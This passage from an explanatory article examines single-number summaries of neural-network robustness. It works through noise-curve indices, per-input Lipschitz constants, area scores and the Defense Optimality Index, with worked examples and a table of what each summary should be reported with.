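| Error at σ = 1, relative to no noise | 94 times | 1.9 times |

The cancer-deaths network scores well because its fitted ceiling is 242 times its noise-free error, so even a 94-fold increase in error is less than halfway from the curve's floor to its ceiling. The heart-disease network's ceiling is only 2.2 times its noise-free error. Doubling the distance between a curve's floor and ceiling would double every increase in error above the floor but leave the index unchanged. The index therefore measures how late the error rises within its own range. This can be useful for comparing the shapes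 of curves, but a better score doesn't mean that a network is more robust.

The index also depends on which other curves are in the comparison, so adding a curve can change how the existing ones rank. MNIST scores 0.17, below heart disease. But the MNIST curve is below the flu-vaccination curve over 12.7% of the range, while the heart-disease curve never is. Adding four copies of the flu-vaccination curve would therefore lower both scores but put MNIST ahead, 0.15 to 0.14.

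### One Lipschitz constant or several

A Lipschitz constant L combines the model's sensitivity to all its inputs into one number. Suppose three models predict a risk score from a patient's blood pressure x₁ and age x₂, both measured in standard deviations:

- Model 1 computes 3x₁ + 4x₂.
- Model 2 computes 5x₁.
- Model 3 computes 5x₂.

All three models have L = 5 under ℓ2. If the clinic knows every patient's age exactly but measures blood pressure with an error of up to 0.1, the score can be off by up to 0.3 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, while the third model's score is unaffected.

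A multivariate Lipschitz analysis gives each input, or group of inputs, its own constant. The constant L_K for a group K is the largest ratio of output change to input change when only the inputs in K vary, taken over all fixed values of the other inputs. For Model 1, the constants are 3 for blood pressure and 4 for age.

For two groups K and M with no inputs in common, the constant for both together lies between two limits under ℓ2:

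max(L_K, L_M) ≤ L_(K and M) ≤ √(L_K² + L_M²).

Given the constants for each input, the overall Lipschitz constant L depends on whether the inputs' effects combine. The functions x₁ + x₂ and max(x₁, x₂) both have a constant of 1 for each input. L is √2 for the sum, because both inputs can change the output at once, but 1 for the maximum, because only the larger input affects the output.

To compute these constants for a network, an analyst can set the first-layer weights to zero for every input outside the group and apply a method such as LipSDP. LipSDP's bound doesn't depend on the network's bias terms, so it holds whatever values the other inputs are fixed at. Multiplying the outside inputs' weights by a number between 0 and 1 instead gives constants ranging from the group's own up to the global L. A chart with one spoke per input can show which inputs the network is most sensitive to.

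Giving each input or group of inputs its own constant works best for tables in which each column means something. A table with 13 columns has 8,191 possible groups, so the analyst has to choose which to examine. For an image, a reader would learn little from a separate constant for each of 784 pixels. Rescaling an input also changes its constant. For example, measuring blood pressure in units half as large halves the constant for blood pressure.

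A Lipschitz constant also needs a stated region. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for small piecewise-linear networks. For one network, the constant was 3.32 when every input stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, 3.61 for a range of ±0.2, 4.12 for ±0.4 and 4.23 for ±1. The constant over all possible inputs was also 4.23. The calculation took 5.1 seconds for the smallest region and about six minutes for all inputs. A reader who took 3.32 to be the global constant would underestimate it by more than a fifth.

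### What summaries are good for

People still need single numbers. Leaderboards have to rank models, and a buyer or regulator has to decide whether a model passes. Developers choosing between hundreds of training runs can't inspect every curve.

Accuracy at one ε can be the right summary for a pass/fail test. If a manufacturer guarantees that a sensor's error stays below 0.02, the buyer needs the accuracy at ε = 0.02 and has little use for the rest of the curve. The application sets ε in this case, so the usual objection that ε is arbitrary doesn't apply.

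When perturbation sizes vary in use and the tester knows roughly how often each occurs, an area weighted by those frequencies is better. Otherwise, an unweighted area is a reasonable default, as long as the report states the range of sizes it covers. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) scores robustness by the area under a curve of how much a model's predictions change under perturbation. The paper rescales perturbation intensity to run from 0 to 1, so the score depends on which actual perturbation counts as 1. As the title indicates, the scores come with confidence regions, which is good practice for any figure that might decide whether a product passes.

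The score also depends on which test inputs are counted. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tests how models that answer questions about images cope when the image resolution changes. Its area score counts only questions that a model answered correctly at the original resolution, to separate robustness from general ability. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly at the original resolution and 81 at every other resolution, all of them among the original 90. Another goes from 50 to 48 in the same way. If the score leaves out the original resolution, the first model gets 0.90 and the second 0.96, even though the first still answers far more questions correctly. A reader therefore needs to see the starting accuracy too. The recommendation to have at least 75 initially correct examples guards against scores based on only a few questions.

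An average over a few test points can miss what happens between them. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that look for causes in time series, describes two ways its own robustness score can mislead. Two steadily falling curves may cross and get nearly the same score, although each would suit a different application. A curve that jumps up and down may also happen to be high at the tested points and so get the higher score. Accuracy on corrupted images and misspelt text can jump like this, but robust accuracy can't, because it can't rise with ε.

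### The Defense Optimality Index

*Adversarial Frontiers* proposes a ranking that doesn't depend on a chosen ε. For each test image, the defence frontier takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves, as if an imaginary model combined the best of all of them. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI = area under this model's curve / area under the defence frontier.

The area under the curve is an average distance, so the DOI is a model's average distance divided by the frontier's. For models A and B, the frontier distances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, which average 0.74. A's DOI is 0.6/0.74 = 81%, and B's is 0.5/0.74 = 68%.

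The index changes some conclusions. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the leading model at the usual ε ranks fourth by DOI. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the model with the highest DOI, 87.7%, ranks third at ε = 8/255. The rankings hardly depended on how many queries the attacks used. In six of the eight combinations of data set and norm, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

The scores depend on the pool of models, which the team acknowledges. Suppose a new model C is wrong on the first four images before any change, but has a distance of 4 on the fifth. Adding it to the pool raises the frontier's average to 1.24, and the scores become 48% for A, 40% for B and 65% for C. A still beats B, because a new model changes the denominator equally for every score and so can't reorder the old ones. But C comes first despite getting four images out of five wrong. The DOI therefore has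 much the same weakness as the average certified radius, in that a few very large distances can outweigh many failures.

The team proposes to fix the reference pool so that everyone compares new defences with the same frontier. Under the published formula, the area then stops where the old frontier reaches zero, which is 1.5 here. C's distance of 4 therefore counts as 1.5, and its score falls to 41%, roughly half of A's. Fixing the pool limits the influence of extreme distances, but a real improvement beyond the old frontier no longer raises a defence's score.

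Including a classifier that always gives the same answer in the pool would make the index unusable. No perturbation makes that classifier mislabel images of the class it always outputs, so the frontier would never reach zero and its area would be infinite.

A DOI is also meaningful only within its own norm, data set and pool. The score of 87.7% isn't an accuracy, and the model with that score labels 66.7% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. The team warns that an area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations, and advises choosing between two defences by the part of the curve that matters in use. The DOI is a better default for a leaderboard than accuracy at one ε, if the leaderboard also shows the curves.

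### What to state beside the number

Each summary needs different information beside it:

| Summary | What a reader needs with it |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at one ε | Norm, units, reason for choosing ε, attack or proof method, accuracy at ε = 0 |
| Area under a curve | Range and spacing of ε, weights, whether initially wrong inputs count |
| Average certified radius | σ, number of noisy copies, α, the largest radius these allow, certified accuracy at several radii |
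| Index fitted to a noise curve | Actual errors, the range tested, how much of the curve is extrapolated |
| Lipschitz constant | Norms, scaling of the inputs, region, whether the value is exact, an upper bound or an estimate |
| DOI | The models in the pool, the attacks, the area before division |

Each of them also needs the number of test inputs and an uncertainty estimate. With 1,000 images, the 66.7% above has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points from the choice of images alone. A better attack could also lower the figure.

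The most useful addition is the distance found for each test input. A file with 1,000 distances per model and norm is small, and a reader can use it to redraw the robust-accuracy curve and apply different weights.
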